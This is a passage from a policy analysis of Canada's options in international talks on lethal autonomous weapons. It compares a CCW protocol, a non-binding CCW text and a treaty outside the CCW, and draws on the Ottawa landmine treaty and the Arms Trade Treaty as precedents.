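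Canada's position overlaps with the text, but less than it appears to. Canada had accepted the measures for human control only as options, and a treaty could make them mandatory. A government that wants to choose among the measures might therefore prefer the text as guidance. This may explain Canada's hesitation better than indecision does.

Canada also had reasons to wait. It had asked in 2024 what gap a treaty would fill, and Singapore's warning about an agreement without the main military powers applies strongly to Canada, whose closest ally is one of them. If Canada accepted a ban that the United States rejected, the two countries would need rules for joint operations, as they already do for landmines. *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (Reevely, 2026) connects the growing pressure on Canada's position to President Trump's attacks on Anthropic, the AI company, and suggests that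 old ideas about AI warfare may no longer apply.

If Canada waits, other countries will write the text. Canada can now put off its choice on the legal form until 2028, but the drafters will have to choose between "shall" and "should" in 2027. The GGE could not agree on that wording for the making and transfer of unlawful weapons.

Canada could propose keeping both words in brackets, as it did in its 2009 space paper, while still having doubts about a treaty. Governments would then negotiate the substance of the rules before deciding whether to make them legally binding. Some obstacles would remain, because a government may accept a strict rule as advice but oppose it as law. But the negotiations would show which states object to the rule itself and which object only to being bound by it.

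Canada could also act at home. An article in Policy Options (2025), a Canadian policy magazine, argued that the country does not need a global treaty to act responsibly. It argued that Canada should define and quantify the required level of human control before buying a weapon, for example by ensuring that people have enough time and information to halt a lethal action. Such a rule would bind only Canada, but it would give Canadian diplomats something specific to put into the draft and share with other governments.

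### What happened when states left the CCW in 1996

Canada has moved weapons treaty negotiations outside the CCW before. In May 1996, the CCW's parties tightened their landmine protocol but could not agree on a ban. That October, at a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning landmines. Austria drafted the treaty, and governments negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

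The Mine Ban Treaty has about 160 parties, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. It also requires more openness than anything proposed for LAWS. Each party reports every year on its stockpiles, minefields and progress in destroying mines. If another party doubts a report, it can ask for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the parties can send a fact-finding mission. Canada later wanted a similar channel for questions about biological declarations.

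China, India, Russia and the United States never joined the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because they thought they might need mines against Russia. Four of those five had co-sponsored the draft articles on autonomous weapons with Canada. A treaty made quickly by willing states can therefore change what most armies do, but it may lose members when the threat of war returns.

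Autonomous weapons are a harder case than anti-personnel mines. By 1997 many armies thought they could manage without mines, and hospitals in dozens of countries were treating the victims. In 2026 armies are still learning how useful autonomy can be, and in Ukraine self-guidance has made drones several times more likely to hit their targets. The mine precedent better fits a narrow rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because states could accept it and still keep systems that shoot down missiles or find and attack radars.

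A South African diplomat chaired the Oslo negotiations on landmines, but in September 2026 South Africa warned against moving the LAWS talks out of the CCW, saying that several parallel forums could deepen divisions. Brazil, Ireland and Norway also wanted a treaty inside the CCW. Reuters reported after the conference that some observers and former military officials thought states should be prepared to consider an outside process. To succeed, such a process would need a government to lead it, as Canada did for landmines in 1996.

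### Three routes to an agreement

States can now aim for a CCW protocol, a non-binding CCW text or a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. The memberships in the table are estimates based on the positions governments took in 2026.

| | CCW protocol | Non-binding CCW text | Treaty outside the CCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely members | States that choose to join, if no party blocks adoption | Most of the 128 parties, probably including the United States | Perhaps many of the roughly 100 states that want binding rules, without Russia, Israel or the United States |
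| Strength of obligation | Binding on members, but consensus would probably weaken the rules | Political commitment only | Binding, and potentially strict |
| Information-sharing | Could require reports, if every party agreed to the requirement | Voluntary exchanges of practice | Could require yearly reports and answers to questions, but only from members |

As the last row shows, a treaty outside the CCW would collect information mainly from states that already agree with each other, although information is most useful between rivals. Brazil and Austria, for example, could exchange excellent reports every year without learning anything about Russian munitions.

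The GGE could take up two non-binding proposals during its 2027 sessions, without waiting for an instrument. At the preparatory meeting, the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply IHL to LAWS, which it said would inform the drafting and build confidence. India wanted the group to discuss how countries put the agreed elements and guiding principles into practice. A delegation could ask, for example, whether a software update triggers a new legal review.

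Voluntary exchange still has the same weaknesses as the biological declarations, because states choose what to report and nobody checks it. The GGE could reduce the first by agreeing on a short list of questions for every government to answer. Russia might decline to answer, but its refusal would then be visible.

A CCW protocol would be the best of the three if it were strong and the major powers joined, but their objections make that unlikely by 2028. Palestine and Panama raised the possibility of a conference under Article 8 of the convention. The 70 parties ready to negotiate are enough to call one despite objections, but opponents could still veto a protocol at the end of the negotiations.

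The Arms Trade Treaty offers a possible precedent for getting past a veto at that stage. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. States could do the same with an instrument on LAWS if one or two governments blocked it in 2028. The Assembly can't make states join, so the largest military powers might still stay out. But unlike the negotiators in Oslo in 1997, supporters would start with a text that those powers had helped to write.
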